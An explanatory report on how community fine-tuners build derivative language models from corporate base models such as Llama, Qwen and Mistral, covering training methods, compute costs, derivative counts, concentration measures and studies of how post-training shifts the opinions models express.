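# How community fine-tuners depend on corporate base models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral

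## What a base model is and how community models are made from it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on very large collections of writing. Most people use these models through a company's website and never handle the weights. In recent years, Meta (Llama), the Chinese firm Alibaba (Qwen) and the French firm Mistral AI (Mistral) have let anyone download the weights of some of their models. Volunteers, universities, small firms and public bodies train these weights a little further for a language, a profession or a point of view, then publish the result, usually on the website Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts about two million models of all kinds on the site.

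This further training is called fine-tuning, and a model that inherits another model's weights is called a derivative. Almost all community language models are derivatives of a few corporate originals. The hundreds of thousands of derivatives may be less diverse in opinion than they appear to be, depending on how much of a model's outlook comes from the original training, how much a fine-tuner can change, and what the companies permit.

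### From raw text to an instruct model

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most work. A developer gathers trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training minimizes the sum of −log p(next token | all previous tokens).

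A base model can continue almost any kind of writing but has no fixed role. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) gives the example of a base model that learns to produce news articles, 1990s web code and forum discussions of fictional romances. A person who types a question into a base model may get an answer or further questions, since both are plausible continuations.

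Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, which answers requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model with the same formula on a much smaller set of example requests and answers. Normally only the tokens of the answer are counted. The model learns to follow a request with a reply because the examples follow that pattern.

Preference optimization often follows. Each example now holds one request and two answers, of which a person or another model preferred one. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference, and minimizes

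−log σ( β × [ log( p(good) / p_ref(good) ) − log( p(bad) / p_ref(bad) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred or the rejected answer, p_ref is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training rewards the model for raising the preferred answer's probability, relative to its starting value, by more than the rejected answer's. The setting β controls how far the model may drift from the reference, and a smaller β allows more drift.

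Meta followed this sequence for its own instruct models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models generated many of the SFT answers, and that DPO, with β set to 0.1, needed less compute than the reinforcement-learning methods Meta also tried and scored higher on instruction-following tests.

A company may publish the base model, the instruct model or both. A fine-tuner who starts from the base has to supply the conversational behavior, while one who starts from the instruct model inherits it, along with the company's decisions about what to refuse and how to speak on contested subjects. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), for example, applied a further round of DPO to Google's Gemma 3 12B Instruct.

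### How Hermes 3 came out of Llama 3.1

The small developer Nous Research built Hermes 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Nous has since released a successor, described in the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), but Hermes 3 is a convenient example because Nous disclosed the data mix, settings and chip time of the main training stage.

Between March and August 2024 the team assembled about 390 million tokens of requests and answers. General instructions made up 61 percent. Most of the rest covered expert subjects, mathematics, role-play, code and the use of software tools, and 10 million tokens were for what the team called steering and alignment. The team deleted refusals from the data and prioritized conversations generated by the strongest available models. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, passes on habits and possibly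 opinions but no weights, so a community model can be built on one company's base model and trained on the outputs of another company's model.

Teknium and colleagues deleted refusals because of their values as well as for quality. They wanted a model that follows its instructions "exactly and neutrally", and they believe guardrails belong in the systems people build around a model.

SFT then ran for four passes over the data. For the smallest model, this took 147 GPU-hours on 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about three hours of running time. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the score for following precise instructions rose from 76.5 after the first pass to 86.6 after the fourth, but the average on a group of common-sense and reading tests fell from 76.9 to 73.6. The team kept the version from the third pass.

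For DPO the team trained an adapter by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and full fine-tuning changes every entry. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and trains only a correction added to it, (α/r) × B × A, where B has r columns and A has r rows. With the Hermes setting of r = 32, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries needs about 262,000 trained numbers, 1.6 percent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA also saves memory during DPO, because switching the adapter off restores the reference model, so no second copy has to be kept in memory. The fine-tuner can publish the adapter as a small separate file or add the correction to W permanently.

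The gains from DPO were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 56.4 to 58.7 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but fell from 44.6 to 43.0 on a broad reasoning set. The team saw so little benefit for the two larger models that it released their SFT versions.

Hermes 3 8B and Meta's 8-billion-parameter instruct model were made from the same base model with different post-training. Hermes scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems (52.9 against 48.8), but much lower on following precise instructions (62.3 against 80.2). None of the published benchmarks measured whether the two models differ in values.

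Other people often continue to work on a model after its release. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, while trying to preserve its behavior. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Longpre and colleagues found a fivefold rise in the use of quantization in download records from 2020 to 2025, and describe a new layer of intermediaries who repackage and adapt other people's models. Merging combines the weights of two or more models number by number, in the simplest case by averaging them, and usually involves no further training. Because the weight matrices have to match, most merges join models made from the same base.

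Knowing which models a model was made from helps predict its benchmark scores. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict scores for 2,934 models on Hugging Face. Adding information on which model came from which raised the correlation between predicted and true scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. This is evidence about skill, and doesn't show whether related models also share opinions.

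### Why almost nobody in the community pretrains

As a standard rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For each token, making the prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the corrections takes about four more.

The table applies the rule to an 8-billion-parameter model and assumes 15 trillion tokens for pretraining. The middle row is continued pretraining, which is more next-token training of an existing model on new raw text. Fine-tuners use it to strengthen a model in a language or subject. All the figures are calculated, not taken from reported bills.

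| Step | Tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.4 million | $4.2 million |
| Continued pretraining | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 9,400 | $28,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 50 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5 | $14 |

The operation counts are in the ratio 300,000 to 2,000 to 1. The GPU-hour figures are based on the speed of the Hermes run, which made four passes over 390 million tokens. That run took about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations and 147 GPU-hours, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour. The price is the H100 rental rate for November 28, 2026, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

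Both inputs are rough. Prices vary with the provider, the type of service and the contract, as S&P Global Energy pointed out when it launched its own price assessments in December 2026. Six weeks before the $2.95 reading, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Those rates would put pretraining at $3.9 million and $5 million. Speed affects the estimate more than price does. The 70-billion-parameter Hermes run works out at about twice as many operations per chip-hour, and a pretraining team that kept its chips equally busy would pay closer to $2 million.

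The price of renting an H100 GPU has also fallen, from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to an index from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. This lowers the cost of training a base model and the cost of fine-tuning one by the same proportion, so the ratio between the rows doesn't change.

At the same rate, the chip time for the real Hermes 3 8B would cost about $430, and for the 405-billion-parameter version about $6,200. Individuals and small groups can afford this, and training adapters takes even less equipment. *Advanced Natural-based interaction for the ITAlian language* (2024) reports that the team adapting Llama 3 to Italian fine-tuned it on a single H100, using free software that reduces memory use and also runs on consumer hardware.

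Pretraining would take such groups too much time as well as too much money. The 48 chips that finished the Hermes SFT in three hours would need more than three years to pretrain a model on 15 trillion tokens. The table covers only one successful run of a small model and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the labor of collecting and cleaning the text. A 405-billion-parameter model would take about fifty times as many operations. Even if a volunteer group raised the money, its model would compete with ones that anyone can already download for free.

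### Open-weight is less than open source

A model described as "open" may be open-weight or open-source. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever the license says and whether or not the developer discloses anything else. Longpre and colleagues reserve the stricter term "open source" for models that meet the definition of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for software, and they class models without disclosure of training data as only open-weight. In their records, which include image and speech models, the share of downloads going to models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, the first year in which downloads of open-weight models exceeded those of open-source ones.

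With a typical corporate base model, a fine-tuner receives the weights, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, configuration files, a license (which may restrict use) and often a technical report. The company keeps the training data, the rules and classifiers used to select pages considered good or safe enough to learn from, and most of the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

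These are serious gaps for questions of viewpoint. Without the data, a fine-tuner cannot check how much Catholic, Marxist or Yoruba writing the model was trained on. They also need the filters to tell whether a perspective is poorly represented because the web holds little of it or because a classifier removed it. With no checkpoints, they cannot return to an earlier stage and steer the rest of pretraining differently, so all adaptation starts from the finished model.

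### Pluralism in one model and across many

An ecosystem of models has viewpoint pluralism when people have access to, and actually use, models that differ in values and perspective, not only in skill or style. Most research on pluralism in AI instead concerns the behavior of a single model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that later work has largely adopted.

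- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. For a question x, its output equals the set W(x) of answers that have suggestive evidence behind them or support from significant parts of the population.
- A steerably pluralistic model takes on a perspective when told to. Given the question and an attribute a, such as "Catholic" or "utilitarian", it produces an answer that faithfully reflects a.
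- A distributionally pluralistic model matches a population. If 60 percent of a country's adults say yes, the model says yes in about 60 percent of its replies. Researchers usually test this against opinion surveys, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as the two in wide use.

An ecosystem can be plural even if every model in it fails all these tests. A Catholic model, a libertarian model and a Confucian model would give users a real choice even though each presented only one side. Conversely, ten thousand derivatives that all gave the same range of reasonable answers would each be Overton-pluralistic, but together they would offer no more than any one of them.

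The difference is largely about who decides. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that someone must determine which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives a model may adopt and which population it should match. If one model dominates, its developer makes these decisions for everyone. Many independent developers could make them differently, provided their models really do differ.

Hermes 3 is close to a test of whether one model could replace many, since its makers built it to adopt whatever worldview its instructions describe. This approach has two difficulties. Sorensen and colleagues warn that heavy alignment toward one outlook can leave a model that no longer steers well toward others. A model may also give the answers a worldview calls for without following its reasoning. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how models apply the decision policies of different organizations, found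 a domain in which models reached similar accuracy but differed widely in how closely their decision process matched the organization's. A model that gives the expected Catholic answers to familiar questions may reason quite differently about a new one.

Some systems fall between the two levels. In Modular Pluralism, a 2024 design by Feng and colleagues, a general model works with several smaller ones, each trained for a particular community, and a further model summarizes their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the range of views by itself. The modular design needs community models that differ from one another, so the ecosystem's problem affects it too.

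Use is the harder half of the definition to satisfy. Longpre and colleagues studied 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads each. A sample of 2,875 of them, drawn from each week's most downloaded models, accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads on the site. A model with an unusual outlook among the rest may have almost no users, even though it is available to everyone.

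## How many community models descend from how few bases

Just twenty organizations published the parents of about 424,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. That figure is the sum of *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on the site that ranks organizations by how many models descend from theirs. The 424,000 derivatives come from 1,854 parent models, an average of about 230 each. They include image, speech and robotics models as well as language models. The main language-model developers in the table are:

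| Developer | Parent models | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 271 | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 350 | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Meta | 72 | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 16,596 | 3,592 | 12,304 | 672 |
| Mistral AI | 55 | 13,554 | 5,974 | 4,388 | 2,116 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 7,439 | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 |

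Each row covers every type of model the developer has released, so OpenAI's row includes older speech and image models as well as gpt-oss, its recent open-weight language models. The table lists Meta's former research account separately as "facebook", with another 14,116 derivatives.

Qwen has nearly a third of the total, mostly because of adapters, which make up 70 percent of its derivatives. Google has more full fine-tunes than Qwen. Adapters take little compute to train, so many of Qwen's derivatives may be small experiments. But adapters are also the most dependent kind of derivative, because they can't run without the parent model's weights.

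### Where the family trees come from

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can declare its parent in a field called base_model. Despite the name, the parent can be an instruct model or another person's fine-tune. Most counts of derivatives start from this field, but researchers apply different rules to it.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. It counts a model as a derivative if the model's label names one of these 1,500 and the model has more than five downloads. It excludes copies that only repackage a model to run on personal computers. Its main figures are shares of each month's new derivatives, so they show what fine-tuners were choosing that month, while the table above shows what has accumulated over the years.

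Longpre and colleagues found that Hugging Face's records often lack details such as a model's ancestry and training methods. Trained annotators filled in these details for the 2,875 heavily downloaded models in the study's sample. This lets the researchers credit a download of an adapted model to the developer of the original instead of the person who uploaded the adapted version.

The counting method matters for models with several generations of ancestors. Hermes 3, from Nous Research, descends from Meta's Llama 3.1, but someone who fine-tunes Hermes 3 would normally name Hermes as the parent. The new model counts toward Nous Research if models are grouped by direct parent, and toward Meta if they are grouped by original base. *hf derivatives monthly* lists 7,683 derivatives under Nous Research.

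*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which Longpre and colleagues also cite, maps the relationships among some two million models on Hugging Face, but at only one point in time. If the label naming a model's parent is missing or false, researchers can look for traces of the parent in the model's weights.

### Why Qwen's total ranges from 113,000 to 300,000

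*The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (Hugging Face, February 2026) counts over 113,000 models that use Qwen as a base, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. Hugging Face (2026) repeated the Qwen figure in its spring review in March. Both articles give a total of over 200,000 when every model that tags Qwen is included. In August, a Hugging Face report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives. Alibaba's own figure that month was more than 300,000.

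Growth explains most of the gap between 113,000 and 151,448. According to the August report, Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, the increase would take six to seven months, so the lower figure dates from about January 2026. The February article seems to date it to mid-2025, but then Qwen would have gained almost no derivatives in the second half of that year. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen accounted for at least 40 percent of new derivatives throughout that period.

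Alibaba's number is harder to explain. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) attributes it to an emailed company statement and doesn't say how the company counted. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, contrasts it with the 151,448 derivatives "on Hugging Face alone", which suggests that the remaining derivatives are on other sites, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope.

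Alibaba may also have used a looser definition, such as counting models that merely tag Qwen. If the number of those models grew as fast as the number that use Qwen as a base, Hugging Face had about 268,000 of them by August, somewhat below 300,000. Outsiders can't check Alibaba's claim of 300,000 until the company publishes how it counted.

### Copies, unused models and missing labels

Many derivatives are the same model in a different file format, such as GGUF, which is used to run models on personal computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published only 54. If the 151,448 derivatives include all these conversions, nearly one in five is a copy whose maker probably wanted it to behave like the original. *hf derivatives monthly* has only 9,564 quantized models for Qwen, so the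 two sources must define the category differently. Lambert and Brand's shares are a better guide to what fine-tuners choose because they exclude such copies.

About half or more of all models also have very few users, although the sources disagree on the share. Hugging Face's spring review says that approximately half have fewer than 200 downloads, while The AI Wire puts the share at 85.6 percent of 2.96 million models for August 2026. New, unused models can't explain the whole difference. Longpre and colleagues studied 851,000 models that all had at least 200 downloads by 2025, but the August percentage leaves only about 426,000 such models, and a model's lifetime downloads don't go down. Longpre and colleagues also counted at most one download per user per day, which should have made their number lower. The August figure must therefore come from a different method or a different set of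 models.

The spring review also overstates how concentrated downloads are. It says that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 percent of downloads, but Longpre and colleagues found that share for their whole sample of 2,875 models.

Missing labels have the opposite effect, since a count based on labels omits any derivative whose uploader left the field blank. Nobody knows whether this happens more often with some families than with others. Merges seem especially hard to record because they have more than one parent. The merge column in *hf derivatives monthly* contains only zeros, yet Longpre and colleagues found that merged models made up 1.3 percent of downloads in their sample in 2025.

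Spam can also distort the shares. Lambert and Brand say Qwen became the leading choice for fine-tuning as early as June 2024, but attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got through their filter.

### Calculating the concentration

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Here s₁ is the first family's share of derivatives, s₂ the second family's, and so on. H is close to 0 when derivatives are spread across many small families and 1 when they all belong to one family. It is also the probability that two derivatives picked at random belong to the same family. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of families, the number of equal-sized families that would give the same H.

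In February 2026, 69 percent of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data came from Qwen. That share alone makes H at least 0.69² = 0.476, so the effective number of families is at most 2.1. Meta's 11 percent adds 0.012 and Google's roughly 10 percent adds 0.010, which raises H to 0.498 and lowers the effective number to 2.0. New derivatives were about as concentrated as if they had all come from two equally large families.

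February may have been unusual, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe a stable pattern from May 2025 to March 2026, in which Qwen had 40 percent or more, Llama and Google's Gemma had about 10 percent each, and every other developer had substantially less. If Qwen had exactly 40 percent, these three families would contribute 0.18 to H, and the remaining 40 percent, divided among developers with less than 10 percent each, could add at most 0.04. The effective number of families would then be between 4.5 and 5.6. A range of about two to five is safer than the February figure alone.

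The same formula applied to the twenty organizations in *hf derivatives monthly* gives an H of 0.16, or about six effective organizations. This count is higher because the table includes image and speech models, where Qwen isn't dominant, and derivatives from years when other developers led.

According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, many more developers released open models in 2025, but fine-tunes were still concentrated on Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek models.

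Counting models by company can also make families look more independent than they are. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, appears under DeepSeek's name, although DeepSeek made it by further training a Qwen model. The AI Wire reports that most American models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models.

### From Llama to Mistral to Qwen

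The leading model family has changed several times in Lambert and Brand's data. The table gives each leader's peak share of new derivatives, along with Qwen's latest share. For each of those months, it also gives the maximum possible effective number of families, which is 1 divided by the square of the leader's share.

| Month | Leader | Share of new derivatives | Effective families, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
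| December 2023 | Mistral | 57% | 3.1 |
| August 2024 | Llama | 44% | 5.2 |
| February 2026 | Qwen | 69% | 2.1 |

For most of 2023, fine-tuners usually started from one of Meta's first two Llama generations or an early Mistral model. In November of that year, 25 percent of new derivatives were still built on Meta's models. Mistral then took the lead with Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Meta regained it after releasing Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July.

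Qwen had 1 percent of new derivatives in January 2024. Lambert and Brand trace its rise to Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024 and which took share from Llama and Mistral. Qwen3, released in April 2025, the same month as Llama 4, extended the lead. By September 2025, Qwen had also passed Llama in total downloads.

The August report, as The AI Wire summarizes it, credits Qwen's success to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which volunteers can most easily afford to fine-tune, receive about 75 percent of the downloads Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Mistral, OpenAI, Nvidia and three Chinese developers combined.

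Fine-tuners still build on Llama, but it is losing ground. It accounted for 11 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was still the most downloaded model of its size in May. The ratios in the August report imply that Llama had about 32,000 derivatives, around 5,000 more than in the February article. Qwen gained about 38,000 over the same period.

Developers who want to run a model without adapting it have largely stopped using Llama. Llama's share of text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosted models, fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only each month's ten most used models, so zero means that no Llama model made the top ten.

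Gemma has kept about 10 percent of new derivatives. Google's models together had 82,506 derivatives in August 2026, more than any other developer's except Alibaba's. Mistral's share has fallen furthest from its peak. Lambert and Brand put the share for all of Europe, including Hugging Face's own small models, at 4 percent in February 2026.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, quickly became popular and were the most downloaded in their size classes by May 2026. Lambert and Brand don't give gpt-oss's share of derivatives, so these figures show that people run the models but not how often they build on them. Heavy use doesn't always lead to many derivatives. For example, DeepSeek's models handled as much as 75.6 percent of the text in OpenRouter's data in June 2025, yet *hf derivatives monthly* lists fewer derivatives for DeepSeek than for Nous Research.

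### Have independent developers gained influence?

Longpre and colleagues offer some evidence that influence has spread. Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70 percent before 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated users rose from 17 to 39 percent. The share of developers outside the top twenty rose from 20 percent to more than half. This last result is the strongest evidence because they counted downloads of adapted models toward the original model's developer, so relabeled copies of corporate models shouldn't add to it.

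Longpre and colleagues calculated the Herfindahl index from downloads for countries and for developers. The two values also fell steeply, from around 0.3 and 0.6 in 2021, before rising again in 2025.

However, this evidence mainly covers models other than text generators, which accounted for only 20 percent of downloads in the sample in 2025, less than image generators. The spread of influence began in late 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, for which thousands of volunteers made adapters in different artistic styles. Lambert and Brand look only at language models and find one family gaining influence.

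The method of crediting original developers also has a gap, because Longpre and colleagues recorded ancestry only for their sample, which covers about half of downloads. Outside that sample, an adapted model presumably stays credited to its uploader, so some of the growth among small developers may come from untraced derivatives. In a version submitted to a journal, Longpre and colleagues describe their subject more cautiously as "download-based concentration dynamics".

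A large part of the community's share also belongs to groups that repackage models. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22 percent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. lmstudio-community alone received 16.4 percent, more than any company. Hugging Face argues in its spring review that such intermediaries now influence which models ordinary users can run. These groups have real power over distribution, but a group that quantizes Qwen well is still making the same model available to more people.

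Independent developers have therefore gained most in adapting and distributing models, while a few sources supply a growing share of the language models that others build on. Unsloth, a community account, adapts and distributes models on a large scale, publishing quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. The August report ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, behind Qwen and Google, and many of the models it publishes are versions of Qwen.

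## How far post-training changes the values a model expresses

Sharing a base model would matter much less for viewpoint pluralism if fine-tuners could easily change the opinions their models give. Researchers have tested this by training models on selected opinions and then questioning them. A few thousand examples can shift a model's answers substantially, in either direction, on the subjects they cover. It is less clear how far the change carries over to other subjects, or even to the same question in a different format.

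### How researchers question a model

These experiments measure expressed values, the stances a model takes when it answers value-laden questions. One common method uses opinion surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the OpinionQA dataset, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans and the answers of 60 demographic groups. The fixed options make a model's answers easy to score, and comparing them with the poll results shows which groups they resemble.

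Open-ended prompts are closer to ordinary use. The model replies in its own words to a question such as whether a country should stop immigration, and a second model classifies the reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. This method can capture refusals and balanced answers, but the results depend on the classifier.

Base models are hard to question about their values because they haven't learned to answer requests. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave survey questions to three base models and found that each picked the first option at least 94.9 percent of the time. They concluded that these answers were not evidence of the models' values.

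In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, and most tests placed most of the models left of center. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families didn't show this leaning. But 42 percent of their responses were invalid, compared with 11 percent for the chat models, and Rozado's reading of a sample matched the automatic scoring only 56 percent of the time. A model that answers at random will also tend to score near the center. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive, so they can't show that post-training caused the leftward leaning.

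Post-training also affects whether a model answers at all. In the same tests, about a third of GPT-4's responses were invalid, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. The figure was below 1 percent for OpenHermes 2.5, a community derivative of Mistral 7B.

Rozado also used SFT to move models to chosen positions on the political spectrum, and reports needing only modest amounts of politically aligned text. Liu and colleagues cite a second early study, *How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that the makeup of an SFT dataset shapes the values a model expresses. Later experiments separated the effects of the training stages.

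### SFT passes on the stance of its data

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked the opinions models expressed during post-training. They started from four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) and saved copies at regular intervals. Each copy answered 550 open-ended questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries.

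The models wrote five replies of up to 256 tokens to each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply was supportive, neutral or opposed, and the team averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93 percent of 25,000 replies.

The main measure is drift magnitude, the probability of a stance after a training stage minus its probability before. If the probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability gets close to its highest or lowest value.

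For SFT, the team compared two popular public datasets. WildChat provided about 256,000 examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca provided about 47,000 that an older OpenAI model had generated. Both are used mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but they affected opinions differently. WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first 9 percent of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral reply by only 0.01 and that of a reply supporting immigration by 0.15.

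These changes matched the stances in the data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Refusals made up 62 percent of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples. A fine-tuner who trains Llama on WildChat therefore passes on GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking sides, perhaps without meaning to. Deleting refusals from the training data, as Nous Research did for Hermes 3, removes some of that tendency.

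The connection between data and opinions is harder to find in finished models. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) examined models' views on U.S. Supreme Court cases and found no significant correlation between the models' political leanings and those of their post-training data. But finished models differ in many ways besides their data, whereas Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on different datasets.

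### Preference optimization needs pairs that disagree

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, comparing DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO trains a separate model to score replies, then adjusts the language model to score higher, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. SimPO doesn't use DPO's frozen reference model and aims to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one by a set margin.

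The paper describes the resulting changes in stance as minimal to none, but some of its figures are larger than that. With UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. DPO changed stances on abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 0.13.

The researchers suspected that the data offered little to learn from. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. The researchers therefore had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposed ones.

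The table shows how much DPO raised the probability of the preferred stance in two models that had already gone through SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Llama 3B, support preferred | Llama 3B, opposition preferred | Qwen3 4B, support preferred | Qwen3 4B, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.16 |
| Action on climate change | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.08 |
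| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | +0.16 | +0.50 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances a model already leans toward but only partly moves it toward others. Qwen's results on climate change fit this conclusion, since training it to oppose climate action reduced the probability of a supportive reply by 0.37, but most of that went to neutral replies. Llama's results on abortion don't fit, because it moved slightly further toward opposition than toward support. Its probability of an opposed reply rose by 0.90, so it ended at 0.90 or higher and opposition became the dominant stance.

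PPO and SimPO had less effect than DPO with the same data. When the preferred answers supported immigration, PPO left Llama's support unchanged and SimPO raised it by 0.15. The researchers attribute the differences to the methods' formulas. But they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, twenty times higher for DPO than for the other two, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its formula.

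### What happens when the data mix opinions

A community dataset may contain several viewpoints, sometimes by accident. Liu and colleagues tested how a model responds to the balance between two viewpoints, using the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. They selected OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

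The party comparison had 200 questions. The team reworded 100 of them 25 times each to make 2,500 training examples, and kept the other 100 to test whether opinions extended to questions outside the training material. They then prepared 11 versions of the dataset, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

Each version went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question, eight in this case, and training favors those that score above the group's average. In paths with more than one stage, every stage before the last used an even mixture of opinions.

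The agreement score compares the number of questions on which the model matches each group's majority:

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

n₁ counts matches with the first group and n₂ counts matches with the second, so a score of 0.5 means the model's answers match both groups equally often. The amplification score measures how much more the model's answers lean toward one group than its training data does. If p is the first group's share of the training answers, amplification is Agr − p when p is above 0.5 and p − Agr when p is below 0.5.

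After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on data with 60 percent Democratic answers, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Democrats on about 72 percent of questions (an agreement score of 0.72), an amplification of 12 percentage points. With 40 percent Democratic answers, the agreement score was 0.26. The model's answers therefore shifted by 46 percentage points when the data shifted by 20.

The next table gives the average amplification on party questions, in percentage points, across all the uneven mixtures from 10 to 90 percent.

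| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

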